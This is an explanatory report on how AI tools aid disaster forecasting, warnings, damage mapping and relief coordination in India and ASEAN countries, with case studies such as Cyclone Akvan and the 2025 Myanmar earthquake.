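Gopalpur is more than 200 kilometres up the coast from Visakhapatnam, so the storm came ashore outside the stretch of coast given in the first two forecasts. The third forecast, issued two days ahead, included Gopalpur but still listed northern Andhra Pradesh as more likely. *Cyclone Akvan springs a surprise on Odisha* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the storm also arrived up to four hours before the forecast time of noon.

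On 18 November, the models disagreed about whether Akvan would strengthen. *Cyclone Akvan's track and intensity remain uncertain as weather models diverge* (Sangomla, 2026) reported that forecasts from ECMWF and AI models suggested it could weaken. Akvan did weaken, but many AI models underestimate the intensity of nearly every strong storm, so a forecaster could not have known that day whether the AI forecasts reflected real signs of weakening or only this bias. To tell the difference, the IMD would need a record of how accurately each model has forecast many storms in the Bay of Bengal.

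### Can AI forecast a storm worse than any in its data?

Critics of AI forecasting argue that a model trained on past weather will fail on unprecedented weather, which is when people most need a warning. Two studies provide good evidence for this. In a 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues trained one version of an AI model, FourCastNet, on all the storms in the record, and another without storms of category 3 and above on the five-step American scale. The second version forecast ordinary weather equally well but could not forecast category 5 storms. In *Science Advances* in April 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models with ECMWF's conventional model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The conventional model was better, and the AI models tended to underestimate the records.

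More encouragingly for this region, when Sun's experiment removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast category 5 storms there with some skill, presumably because it had learned from the other basins. The Bay of Bengal has few very strong cyclones on record, so an AI model for it should also learn from Pacific typhoons.

The AI models in both studies belong to an earlier generation and gave single forecasts, so Chalumeau and colleagues tested ensembles instead. They found that the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble was larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole. One would expect the reverse if the models could only handle ordinary weather. The link between strong winds and low central pressure was also almost as close in the AI forecasts as in the reference data, although the forecast winds were too weak.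 DeepMind says its cyclone model helped American forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica in 2025. It now runs 1,000 forecasts for each storm so that they at least include rare outcomes.

The objection therefore no longer holds for storm tracks, but it still holds for the strongest winds, the heaviest rain and record temperatures. A hurricane-strength storm is not necessarily a record-breaking one. Because all 178 storms in the French test did occur, the test could not show how often an AI model forecasts a cyclone that never forms. Until someone measures this for the Bay of Bengal and the South China Sea, a weather service would be wise to run AI models alongside a physics-based one and to take the more severe forecast seriously when they disagree.

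### River floods and the monsoon

Google's river forecasts began with a pilot in the Indian city of Patna in 2018. The current system first estimates how much water will flow down a river, then which land the water will cover. The flow model is a neural network with a memory that it updates as it processes the past year's weather day by day. This memory comes to reflect how wet the ground is and how much snow has built up. The model then processes the weather forecast for the next seven days.

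The main difficulty is that most rivers in poorer countries have no gauge. Hydrologists normally tune a model to each river using years of readings, which is impossible without a gauge. Google's researchers instead trained a single model on data from 5,680 gauges around the world, along with facts about each catchment, such as its slope, soil and climate. The model can then forecast a river without a gauge by using patterns from similar rivers. To test this, the researchers left some gauges out of training and forecast those rivers as if they had none. This is a stricter test than the random splits that made some of the landslide maps look more accurate than they were.

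In results published in *Nature* in 2024, an AI model predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading European global system did on the day itself, or more so. For floods that occur about once in five years, it was at least as accurate as that system was for yearly floods. By late 2024, the model's forecasts covered about 100 countries. They are free, which suits countries such as Laos and Timor-Leste. But they are designed for rivers that rise over days, not for flash floods, which can follow a cloudburst in a steep valley within an hour or two, or for dam releases, which can flood a town even when it isn't raining.

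India's most developed use of AI forecasting is for the monsoon. A farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the seed if the rain then stops for two weeks. In 2025, the agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message, up to four weeks ahead. The rains came early that year and then stalled, and the forecasts had predicted the pause.

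In May 2026 the IMD launched its own version, which combines conventional models with AI. Every Wednesday it gives the probabilities for the monsoon's progress over the next four weeks, with an error of around four days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). It covers 3,196 blocks, the administrative areas below a district. An error of that size matters much more to a farmer choosing which day to sow than to one deciding whether to buy seed this month.

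Some evidence suggests that such forecasts change what farmers do. In an experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave some farmers a long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on inputs. The forecast did not use AI, but farmers would presumably respond the same way to one that did.

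### What the weather services run

No weather service in the region lets AI take over its warnings, and in India, the Philippines, Vietnam and Indonesia, forecasters at the national service still decide what the public is told. The Indian ministry's account of the IMD's cyclone warnings lists conventional models first and mentions machine learning only as part of Mission Mausam, a modernisation programme that began in early 2025. The Philippine service, PAGASA, has worked with an American company, Atmo, on AI forecasts. Vietnam's forecasting centre has used AI to identify storms in satellite images, and Indonesia's BMKG has been developing machine learning for its work on both weather and earthquakes.

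Cost is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and anyone has been able to download it since August 2026. A compact version runs in a free online notebook. The scarce resource is people who can check such a model against local storms, year after year, and know when to distrust it. India and ASEAN could share that work fairly cheaply, since the Bay of Bengal's storms reach India, Myanmar and Thailand.

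### Earthquakes and tsunamis

Earthquakes are harder to forecast than storms because they begin kilometres underground, on faults whose stress nobody can measure directly, while storms develop over days in an atmosphere that satellites can observe. No public agency issues predictions of the day, place and size of an earthquake. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas reported that their AI had correctly forecast 14 earthquakes during a seven-month trial in China, with one miss and eight false warnings. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within about 320 kilometres, which leaves an area too large to evacuate for a week.

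Computers can detect an earthquake after it has begun and warn people before the shaking reaches them. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves at about 6 kilometres a second, followed by slower, destructive ones at about 3.5. Suppose a sensor near the epicentre picks up the first waves after 3 seconds and the software needs another 5 to confirm them and send an alert. In a town 100 kilometres away, the destructive waves arrive after 29 seconds, which leaves about 20 seconds to get under a table or stop a lift. In a town 25 kilometres away, they arrive after 7 seconds, before the alert. Machine learning helps to find the first waves in noisy recordings and to estimate the earthquake's size sooner. Faster alerts can reach more towns in time, but not the people closest to the fault.

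Google's earthquake alert system uses the motion sensors in Android phones as seismometers, so it can work without a dense national network. When a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the southern Philippines in November 2023, the system issued its first alert 18 seconds after the rupture began. People near the epicentre had up to 15 seconds' warning before the strongest shaking, and some further away had a minute. From 2021 to 2024, the system issued alerts on more than 1,200 occasions, and only three were false alarms. But it largely failed in Türkiye in February 2023, when it underestimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake and sent its most urgent alert to only 469 phones. Google's researchers later calculated that an improved version would have sent that alert to about 10 million phones.

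Tsunamis allow more time because a wave takes minutes or hours to cross the sea. India's tsunami centre in Hyderabad, which also serves other countries around the Indian Ocean, aims to issue its first bulletin about ten minutes after an earthquake. Centres like it store thousands of simulated tsunamis and look up the closest match. A neural network trained on such simulations can estimate wave heights within seconds of the first sensor readings. The 2004 tsunami took about two hours to reach the Indian mainland, so saving a few minutes there would have made little difference. In the Indonesian city of Palu in 2018, the first waves came within minutes of the earthquake, and even an instant, accurate forecast would have given people hardly any time. On such coasts, the shaking itself is the best warning, so the best preparation is to teach children to run uphill when they feel it.

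### Nine correct warnings and fifty false ones

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. For example, a river town might flood on 10 of every 1,000 days. A system that detects 90 per cent of flood days would give 9 correct warnings and miss one flood day. If it also raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other 990 days, it would give about 50 false warnings. Only about 15 per cent of its roughly 59 warnings would be correct.

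The company selling the system could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, since it is right on about 950 of the 1,000 days, but a system that never gave a warning would be right on 990. Officials should therefore ask what share of floods a warning tool catches and what share of its warnings come true. To make half the warnings come true without missing more floods, the engineers in this example would have to cut false alarms from 5 per cent of dry days to less than 1 per cent.

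Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on the cost of acting on a warning (C) and the loss that acting would avoid (L). Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and saves p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. Meteorologists therefore recommend acting when p is greater than C divided by L. If evacuating the town costs 200,000 US dollars and would avoid a loss of 4 million, the threshold is 5 per cent. The chance of a flood after a warning is 15 per cent, so the town should evacuate every time it is warned. Over the 1,000 days, it would spend about 12 million dollars on 59 evacuations and avoid 36 million in losses.

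If each evacuation cost 800,000 dollars, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and the same warnings would no longer justify evacuating. At 15 per cent, the town could still take cheaper precautions, such as moving ambulances and school records to high ground.

The best forecast can therefore differ from one user to another. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced DeepMind's FGN, scores cyclone forecasts partly by relative economic value. This is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a user would get, and it depends on how much precautions cost that user compared with the loss they would prevent. A model may be very useful to a port that closes at a 5 per cent risk but less useful to an airline that waits until the risk reaches 50 per cent.

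The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. An ensemble that underestimates peak winds will put too few of its forecasts above the danger level. An official who has promised to act at a probability of 5 per cent may then see 2 per cent and wait.

L includes lives, so engineers cannot work it out from weather data alone. The two thresholds in the example of the forty villages came from different judgements about L. If L counts only property, a poor settlement gets a higher threshold than a rich one for the same danger, and so a later warning. C also differs between people. A civil servant loses an afternoon to a false alarm, while a day labourer loses the money for that day's food. A government that pays evacuees for lost wages can more easily justify lowering the threshold, and more people will probably leave when warned.

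Odisha's preparations for Akvan followed this rule, whether or not anyone calculated it. *Daily weather tracker* (Dayanidhi, 2026) reports that by 18 November, when the forecasts still pointed mainly to Andhra Pradesh, Odisha was preparing to evacuate more than 200,000 people. The storm then came to Odisha. If officials had prepared only for the most likely outcome, they would have had less than two days to start from nothing. The preparations were sensible given what anyone knew at the time, even though the winds turned out weaker than forecast.

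### From the forecast to the person

The floods of November 2025 on Sumatra show how little a forecast can achieve by itself. Their main cause was Cyclone Senyar, which, according to Wikipedia's *2025 North Indian Ocean cyclone season*, was the first recorded cyclone to form in the Strait of Malacca. The head of BMKG said afterwards that its regional office had warned of extreme weather eight, four and two days before. Yet there was no evacuation on the scale the floods required.

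A warning of "extreme weather" across a province is correct but hard to act on. A family cannot learn from it whether their stream will rise, how high, or where to go, and people hear such warnings often in the rainy season. Hardly anyone in the province had lived through a cyclone. Local governments had to turn the forecast into an order to leave particular villages, which a better weather model would not have done. AI could help identify the villages at risk by combining the rain forecast with maps of slopes, rivers and houses, if the maps include those villages.

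Warnings also have to reach people quickly. Text messages go out one by one and can take hours when networks are busy. Many people in Bangkok received the official text more than an hour after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025 shook the city. With cell broadcast, each mast sends one signal to every compatible phone in range, without a list of numbers, and the phone sounds an alarm even if it is on silent. Masts in neighbouring valleys can send different messages. The Philippines has used cell broadcast for years, and Thailand began testing it nationally in May 2025. Cell broadcast still fails when masts lose power, and some old phones cannot receive it.

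The number of alerts sent is a poor measure of how many people they helped. During Cyclone Ditwah, the Indian authorities delivered almost 13 million alerts in Tamil Nadu, according to the Ministry of Earth Sciences, but the ministry does not report how many recipients read them or left home. In neighbouring Sri Lanka, where the storm lingered for days, 647 people died, according to Wikipedia. The two places cannot be compared directly because Sri Lanka took the direct hit, but critics there complained that many official warnings came in Sinhala and English, with the Tamil version late or missing.

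Translation is one of the easier tasks for today's language models. A disaster agency could prepare standard warnings in every local language before the season, have native speakers approve them, and let software fill in the place and time. Unchecked live translation is riskier, because people could die if "move to the upper floor" becomes "move upstream". Even a warning in the right language may fail if people don't know its terms. Before Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, forecasters correctly warned of a storm surge, but many people in Tacloban did not know the term and later said they would have fled if warned of a "tsunami".

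Phones can vibrate, flash and read text aloud, so a single alert can reach both deaf people who cannot hear a siren and blind people who cannot see a map, if its designers plan for that. People who cannot walk need someone to fetch them, so a neighbour or an official must know where they live and have a vehicle ready. An extra day of warning helps them more than anyone else, provided that somebody uses it to fetch them early.

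Finally, people have to believe the warning. Agencies can limit the loss of trust from false alarms by stating the chance of a hazard in plain words, explaining afterwards why they warned, and admitting mistakes. Bangladesh, where a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, relies on tens of thousands of trained volunteers who walk through their own villages with flags and megaphones. These volunteers now pass on far better forecasts than their predecessors had, and villagers listen to them because they know them.

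## How does AI help coordinate the response?

After a disaster, officials have to send help before they know exactly what has happened. The first 72 hours matter most after an earthquake, because few people trapped under rubble survive much longer. On the first day, AI can help map damaged buildings from satellite images and sort calls and messages. It can summarise reports as they come in, then help plan routes and supplies, and later help choose who receives aid. Of these uses, damage mapping has the longest record in real disasters.

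### How to make a damage map

Most damage maps take four steps, whether a person or a computer does the looking:

1. **Get the images.** Analysts need a satellite image from after the disaster and preferably one from before it. The images have to be sharp. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Sentinel Asia, a disaster-monitoring network that includes Asian space agencies, found that images with 2-metre detail did not show the state of individual buildings, while images with half-metre detail did.
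2. **Add the building outlines.** These usually come from maps made in advance, so a house missing from the map cannot show up as damaged.
3. **Give each building a damage class.** The usual training collection, xBD, has four classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. It covers more than 850,000 buildings in 19 disasters.
4. **Check on the ground.** Somebody visits a sample of the buildings and compares them with the map.

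Many AI models compare images taken before and after a disaster and predict a damage class for each building. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Microsoft's AI for Good lab that needs only the later image, because the earlier one may be out of date or missing. An analyst draws shapes on the image around some damaged buildings, some intact ones and some open ground. A small model learns from those shapes alone and then classifies every pixel in the image. If the model marks 150 of the 200 pixels in a building's outline as damaged, the building scores 75 per cent. One round of drawing, training and checking takes an hour or two. In a faster version, the analyst clicks on a few buildings and a simpler model rates all the others within seconds.

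Such maps cannot show damage that is invisible from above. A block of flats may have cracked columns under an intact roof, and its residents need to stay out as much as neighbours whose building is visibly ruined.

### Myanmar, March 2025

The earthquake struck near Mandalay shortly before 1 p.m. on 28 March. Within hours, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, asked the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) for a first picture of the damage. UNOSAT activated the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, under which space agencies supply images after a disaster. Eight other mapping groups joined, including India's National Remote Sensing Centre and the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. Indian and Southeast Asian specialists were already contributing to the same disaster response almost twenty months before the Manila summit.

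Microsoft's lab made the best-known AI map. A satellite passed over Mandalay just after sunrise on Saturday, but clouds hid the city. According to O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft’s AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role in the aftermath*, usable images reached the lab early on Saturday afternoon, Myanmar time, about a day after the earthquake. The lab then built a model for Mandalay alone. By Monday it had shared the results with aid groups, including the Red Cross, and warned that they needed checking on the ground.

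Most of the other maps did not depend on AI. UNOSAT's *M7.7 28 March 2025 Sagaing Earthquake, Satellite-Based Comprehensive Damage Assessment Report* (2025) lists its method as "photo-interpretation", meaning that people compared the images by eye. UNOSAT published early counts two days after the earthquake in *Damage Assessment in Sagaing and Mandalay, Myanmar as of 30 March 2025*. The Myanmar Information Management Unit (MIMU), which serves aid agencies in the country, passed on a count for Mandalay city in *Damage Density Analysis from UNOSAT*. MIMU also made its own map, and its staff did some field checks. Researchers at the United Nations University used radar, according to MIMU's *Vulnerable Construction Turned Myanmar Earthquake into Widespread Catastrophe, Finds UNU Analysis*.

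| Map | Method | Area | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, by 31 March | AI model made for the city | Mandalay | 515 at least 80% damaged; 1,524 more at 20–80% |
| UNOSAT, 30 March | Analysts reading images | 340 km² in Sagaing and Mandalay | 1,095 damaged; 1,325 possibly damaged |
| UNOSAT and partners, preliminary | Analysts reading images | Mandalay city, 110 km² | 1,076 destroyed or damaged; 519 possibly damaged |
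| MIMU | Satellite images and some field checks | Parts of Mandalay and Sagaing | 1,853 destroyed or damaged; 2,290 possibly damaged |
| UNOSAT and partners, June | Analysts reading images | 4,236 km² in seven regions | 8,116 destroyed or damaged; 20,556 possibly damaged |
| United Nations University, June | Radar | Seven cities and towns | More than 157,000 likely damaged |

For Mandalay, the AI map shows about 2,000 damaged buildings and the analysts' map about 1,600. These totals are similar, but the maps use different boundaries and damage classes and may not mark the same buildings. The radar study found more than five times as many damaged buildings as UNOSAT's final count, in what seems to be a smaller area. Radar detects changes in how the ground reflects a signal, so it can pick up damage that a photograph misses, but also changes unrelated to damage. A government that used the radar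 count to order roofing sheets would buy several times as many as one that used UNOSAT's.

The early maps were made quickly but covered little ground. On 3 April, six days after the earthquake, European radar satellites gathered the data for a much wider map by the Earth Observatory of Singapore. This map covered about 158,000 square kilometres, according to MIMU's *Damage Proxy Maps (for field use and further analysis)*. Sang-Ho Yun, who directs the Singapore team, said that even then "very little information about the extent and level of damage" was available, as quoted in the observatory's *Widespread transboundary damage by the M7.7 earthquake that struck Myanmar*.

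### What the maps were used for

OCHA had more than 2,000 places to assess and too few people to visit them all. It chose 700, using UNOSAT's damage maps and information on security, transport and population density. It gave priority to hard-to-reach places with visible destruction, then accessible places with visible destruction, then places with little visible damage. UNOSAT (2025) reports that OCHA also shared the maps with the World Food Programme to help decide where to put warehouses. An OCHA official estimated that turning to organisations outside the UN could have delayed the first assessment by three to seven days.

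This is good evidence that the maps affected decisions. In the same document, UNOSAT also credits them with shortening the deployment of field teams "by weeks", but it is describing its own service and offers no comparison with a response that lacked the maps. It also gives no evidence that anyone was rescued sooner.

When connections failed, field staff could not open the live web map and relied on PDF files. One version of the Singapore team's radar map was only 25 kilobytes, small enough for a weak phone signal. An agency buying a damage-mapping system should ask how the maps will reach people in a town with no internet.

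### How often are the maps right?

Aid workers in Myanmar uploaded more than 1,000 geotagged photographs, which UNOSAT used to check its maps. But the workers went where the maps already showed clusters of damage, so their visits can reveal false alarms but are much less likely to find damaged buildings that the analysts missed. Robinson and colleagues publish accuracy figures for several disasters, but none for Myanmar.

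Later AI work on the earthquake cannot fill this gap. *A Deep Learning Framework for Rapid Building Damage Detection*, by Russo, Tapete and colleagues (2026), describes a model trained on radar and optical images of Mandalay and Sagaing, using 1,729 buildings that UNOSAT's analysts had marked as damaged. The researchers tested the model against the same analysts' labels, so a high score means that its results match the judgments of people looking at satellite images. They also counted only the most severely damaged buildings as damaged and all others as intact, which probably mislabeled some moderately damaged houses.

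The February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye offer a better test because researchers had a very large set of ground observations. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025) scored four damage maps against these observations. It used F1, a measure that combines the share of damaged buildings a map finds with the share of the buildings it marks as damaged that actually are. A perfect map scores 1. The radar map scored 0.47, while three maps based on optical images scored 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. The optical maps included both machine learning and human interpretation, so people did badly too. The researchers made the radar map themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap is wide.

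Another team checked Microsoft's Türkiye map against the known condition of health facilities. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the map correctly left 94 per cent of the undamaged facilities unmarked but found only 43 per cent of the damaged ones. Grouping the results by area raised the share found to 71 per cent, so the map was more useful for choosing a district than a building.

Microsoft reports much better figures for other disasters. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, its map showed 96 per cent of the damaged buildings in Black River, and 82 per cent of the buildings it marked were damaged. In Toamasina, Madagascar, after a cyclone in February 2026, the figures were 97 and 79 per cent. However, the lab checked these maps against people's reading of the images, so damage that neither the people nor the model could see from above does not count as an error. In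 Black River, cloud also hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings, and the accuracy figures do not cover those. The lab's map of a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, did well against a ground survey, showing 80 per cent of the damaged buildings. That may be because a tornado tears off roofs, while an earthquake can wreck a building and leave its roof in place.

### When a model meets a new disaster

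An AI model that has learned from past disasters would save the most time, because nobody would have to label images of the new disaster first, but it also tends to be the least accurate. *BRIGHT* (2025) presents a collection of optical and radar images from disasters around the world and tests models on it in two ways. In the usual test, models train on some buildings from a disaster and predict others from the same one. In the harder test, they map a disaster from which they have seen no labelled examples. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas, with 100 per cent for a perfect map. Models typically scored 48 to 52 per cent in the usual test but below 40 per cent in the harder one. A small number of labelled examples from the new disaster improved every model.

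How well a damage-assessment model works also depends on which disasters it was trained on. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) trained one group of models on the xBD dataset and another on floods in Pakistan, then tested both on disasters outside their training data. Performance dropped significantly, and the models trained only on floods generally did worse. A model trained only on a country's monsoon floods therefore cannot be relied on to work after an earthquake.

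Agencies can copy a stricter design from *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026), which keeps whole disasters out of the source data. For a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the researchers also removed every other tornado, so the model had to adapt to a type of disaster that was not in its source data. An ASEAN version might exclude every earthquake, or every disaster in Laos.

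These results explain why Microsoft built a separate model for Mandalay. "The Earth is too different, the natural disasters are too different," its chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, told O'Brien. A local model does not need many labels. Robinson and colleagues tested the faster version of their tool on xBD, using AUC, the same ranking measure as for the landslide maps. With 1 per cent of the available labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best model scored 0.84, and with half the labels it scored 0.92. A conventional model trained on every label scored 0.88.

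For the region's disaster agencies, a few people who can label images on the first night may therefore be more useful than a large model bought in advance. In 2025, the International Charter Space and Major Disasters described damage assessment as "still largely manual" in its *AI Model Challenge for Earthquake Response*. ESA's *AI prediction of earthquake damage in Mandalay* (2025) reports that the Charter held a contest to automate the work, with Mandalay as one of the final test sites.

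### Calls and messages

Emergency lines can receive more calls in an hour after a disaster than in a normal day. Software can turn speech into text, translate it, group calls about the same collapsed building, and move the most urgent to the top of the queue. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from ordinary ambulance calls. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, software analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received the alerts recognised 93 per cent of confirmed cases, compared with 90 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than one alert in five was correct, so dispatchers may have learned to ignore them.

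If a system ranks places by the number of messages they send, a village with no working phone mast will come last. Dispatchers can guard against this by treating an unusual silence as a reason to send someone.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also rewrite the same information for different users. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prototype that turns social media posts into reports for the police and other services. Officers can ask it questions, such as how many homes a fire has destroyed. But such models sometimes produce false information, and *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that this could include a false evacuation route.

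### Situation reports that look complete

Aid agencies coordinate their work using situation reports, which are dated summaries of needs, actions and key figures. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 such reports written by two DeepSeek language models with 121 written by professional organisations. The reports covered five past disasters, including Cyclone Idai in Mozambique and the Kerala floods of 2018. For each AI report, the model received up to 400 English-language tweets from a single day.

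Kumar listed 15 kinds of information found in professional reports, such as casualties, access and food, and had other AI models score each report on how many it covered. For Cyclone Idai, one scoring model gave the best AI reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional ones 0.821, effectively a tie. The other three scored the professional reports higher.

The figures in the AI reports were much worse. For the three disasters with the most data, the AI reports included only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. Even for deaths, injuries and missing people, they included 13 to 52 per cent. About 15 per cent of the figures in the AI reports also appeared in the official ones. For Kerala the share was 6 per cent, though Kumar had only eight pairs of reports to compare.

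Few of these errors seem to be invented figures. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the figures in the AI reports matched a number in that day's tweets. The rest may include invented figures, totals and rounded numbers. The larger problem was that most official figures never appeared in the tweets, so a more capable model with the same input could not have found them. If people on social media repeat a rumour of 50 deaths, the model may put it under a heading in its report, and an official may mistake it for a confirmed count.

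In all 12 comparisons, the AI reports also included their date, source and issuing organisation less often than the professional reports did. Some contained phone numbers and email addresses from the posts. Kumar recommends treating such drafts as unverified and never circulating them under an agency's name.

Better sources may give better reports. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that works from humanitarian documents and retrieves passages to support its answers. Five humanitarian experts judged it favourably, and the study concludes that such systems can write accurate and verifiable reports, although running costs limit real-time use. The experts can say whether a report is useful, but they may not notice a wrong figure unless they check it against the original. Like Kumar's study, this one tested only past disasters,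 so neither can show whether officials decide faster or better with an AI draft.

### Routes and supplies

Ordinary optimisation software handles much of route planning without machine learning. The difficulty after a disaster is knowing which roads are open. Suppose a lorry can reach a town in four hours over a bridge or in seven by a longer road. The bridge is three hours away, so if it has collapsed, the driver must come back and take the longer road, which makes 13 hours in all. If the chance of a collapse is 20 per cent, the bridge route takes 5.8 hours on average and is the better choice, but at 50 per cent it takes 8.5 hours. The longer road is better once the chance of a collapse exceeds one in three.

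A damage map improves that estimate. In Myanmar, UNOSAT and its partners found about 314 places with damaged or possibly damaged roads and bridges. Microsoft's tool does not yet map roads as a standard option. Even a perfect road map would not show checkpoints or fuel shortages, so planners still need drivers' reports.

Minimising the average delivery time may be the wrong goal for routing software, because the software will tend to serve towns near the depot first and leave a remote valley until last. Officials can instead set a maximum wait for every village, though this makes the average longer.

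### Choosing whom to aid

Togo provides the best-measured case of using AI to choose who receives aid. In 2020, during the pandemic, its government wanted to send cash to poor people in rural areas but had no register of their incomes. Researchers first used satellite images and other data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small districts). They then surveyed several thousand people by phone and trained a model to estimate living standards from phone records, such as how often people called and how much credit they bought. The model was used to estimate the poverty of other subscribers, and the programme, Novissi, paid the poorest through their phones.

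The main measure of such a programme is its exclusion error, the share of poor people it wrongly leaves out. In *Nature* in 2022, Emily Aiken and colleagues reported that the phone method reduced this error by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing people by area. If choosing by area missed 60 of every 100 poor people, for example, the phone method would miss between 47 and 58. The error was 9 to 35 per cent higher than it would have been with methods based on a full register of households, but Togo had no such register. People without a phone could not receive anything.

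In a later randomised trial of Novissi, surveys showed that the cash improved people's food supply and mental health, but estimates from phone data did not detect the improvement. This result is more worrying for disaster work. Phone records seem to be better at showing who has been poor for years than whose life has just changed, since a fisherman who lost his boat yesterday still has last month's calling pattern.

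Aid after a disaster therefore needs information on losses as well as poverty. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's damage maps and poverty data to choose areas in the United States, then sent low-income households there 1,000 dollars each. An agency in India or the Philippines could do the same with its own maps, but errors in the maps would affect who receives aid. If a map finds 43 per cent of damaged buildings, as in the check of Turkish health facilities, families in the rest need a way to report their losses in person. Using phone records also raises privacy questions, which a later section covers.

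### What the AHA Centre and the NDMA use now

The AHA Centre already runs information systems, but their published functions do not depend on AI. According to the Centre, its Disaster Monitoring and Response System maps hazards in real time, and staff can add layers for population, roads, airports and seaports. The Pacific Disaster Center in Hawaii built the system in 2012, and the United States Agency for International Development funded it and its upgrades up to 2024, according to *Disaster Monitoring and Response System (DMRS)*. The American government closed that agency in 2025, so the next upgrade will probably need another funder.

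India's NDMA runs a nationwide alert system that sends warnings in local languages to chosen areas. It connects five forecasting agencies with the states' disaster authorities, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Strengthening Disaster Management*. The India Disaster Resource Network, a national database of response resources, is more useful for relief work. Deccan Chronicle's *Beyond Relief and Rescue* reports that the database gained more than 500,000 records between June 2016 and July 2026. The NDMA also developed a decision-support system for cyclones, which officials used during Biparjoy and Michaung in 2023, according to Construction World's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Disaster Management*.

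| System | Status | Stated role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AHA Centre's monitoring system | Working since 2012 | None |
| NDMA's alert system | Working nationwide | None |
| India Disaster Resource Network | Working | None |
| NDMA's cyclone decision support | Used in recent cyclones | None |
| India's National Disaster Database | Required by a 2025 law | Agencies encouraged to use advanced analytics |
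| NDMA's flood and cloudburst sensors | Announced | AI sensors in upland areas |

The last row comes from The Secretariat's *Artificial Intelligence To Be Harnessed For Mitigating Natural Disasters*, which says the NDMA "has been working towards" installing the sensors. Digital Watch's *National Disaster Management Authority* (2026) summarises a session the NDMA held in February 2026 on building AI into national disaster institutions. Neither the sensor project nor the session is a working tool for coordinating relief.

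A modest first project could connect existing systems. India's National Remote Sensing Centre can map damage, the AHA Centre has a regional map that could display it, and India's resource database is a model for listing the boats, generators and rescue teams available nearby. Staff from both sides could practise on images of a past disaster, such as the Sumatra floods, and compare their map with local records of which houses collapsed. They would then know how many damaged buildings they tend to miss before they use such a map to decide where to send a helicopter.

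## What data would the countries have to share?

Almost every AI tool described so far works better with data from more than one country. In Manila, India and ASEAN promised to share satellite data, seismic readings and weather forecasts, voluntarily and within national law. Prokerala uses the word "including" before this list, so the governments could add to it. The reported list does not include river levels, although floods are among the hazards the two sides want to warn people about. It includes weather forecasts but not the observations behind them, which are more useful to an AI weather model than another service's forecasts.

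### What AI needs the data for

A model can be trained on data that is years old, but it needs live data, sometimes within seconds, to make each forecast. Someone also has to check the forecasts against records of what happened.

| Data | Training | Live input | Checking | If missing or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Labelled images of past disasters | Images of today's storm or flood | Later images and ground surveys | Rescuers start without a damage map |
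| Seismic and sea-level readings | Past earthquakes and simulated tsunamis | Ground shaking and wave height | Waves measured at the coast | Wrong size or location; no way to confirm the wave |
| Weather observations | Decades of past weather | Current pressure, wind and moisture | Actual rain and wind | The forecast starts from the wrong conditions |
| River levels and dam releases | Years of readings from many rivers | The level upstream | Peak level in the town | The flood may arrive before the warning |

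Suppose a flood takes 12 hours to travel from a gauge near a border to a town downstream. If the upstream country sends a reading every hour, the town gets at least 11 hours' notice. If it sends readings only at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the river starts to rise at the gauge at 8.30 a.m., the town finds out half an hour before the water arrives. A better model could estimate the rise from satellite measurements of rain, but it could not replace the missing readings.

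Laos depends on upstream data. Its floods usually come between May and September, as monsoon rain gathers in the upper Mekong basin, according to CREWS (2025), an international initiative that funds warning systems in poorer countries.

### The tsunami network

The most developed exchange is the Indian Ocean tsunami warning system. India and Indonesia already run two of its three forecasting centres, and Australia runs the third. According to ICG/IOTWMS, the intergovernmental group that coordinates the system, the centres send alerts to 28 countries and took over from an interim American and Japanese service that ended in 2013.

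Seismometers detect the earthquake, sensors on the deep seabed detect the passing wave, and tide gauges confirm it at the coast, as Open's *In two decades, India has learnt to detect tsunamis before they strike* explains. The three providers post their forecasts on password-protected websites. Each country's warning centre then decides what to tell the public, according to Padmanabham and Al-Ismaili's *Status and Plans of Tsunami Watch Operations in the ICG/IOTWMS* (2026). Governments therefore accept shared forecasts but keep control of their warnings, an arrangement that could be a model for sharing AI forecasts of cyclones or floods.

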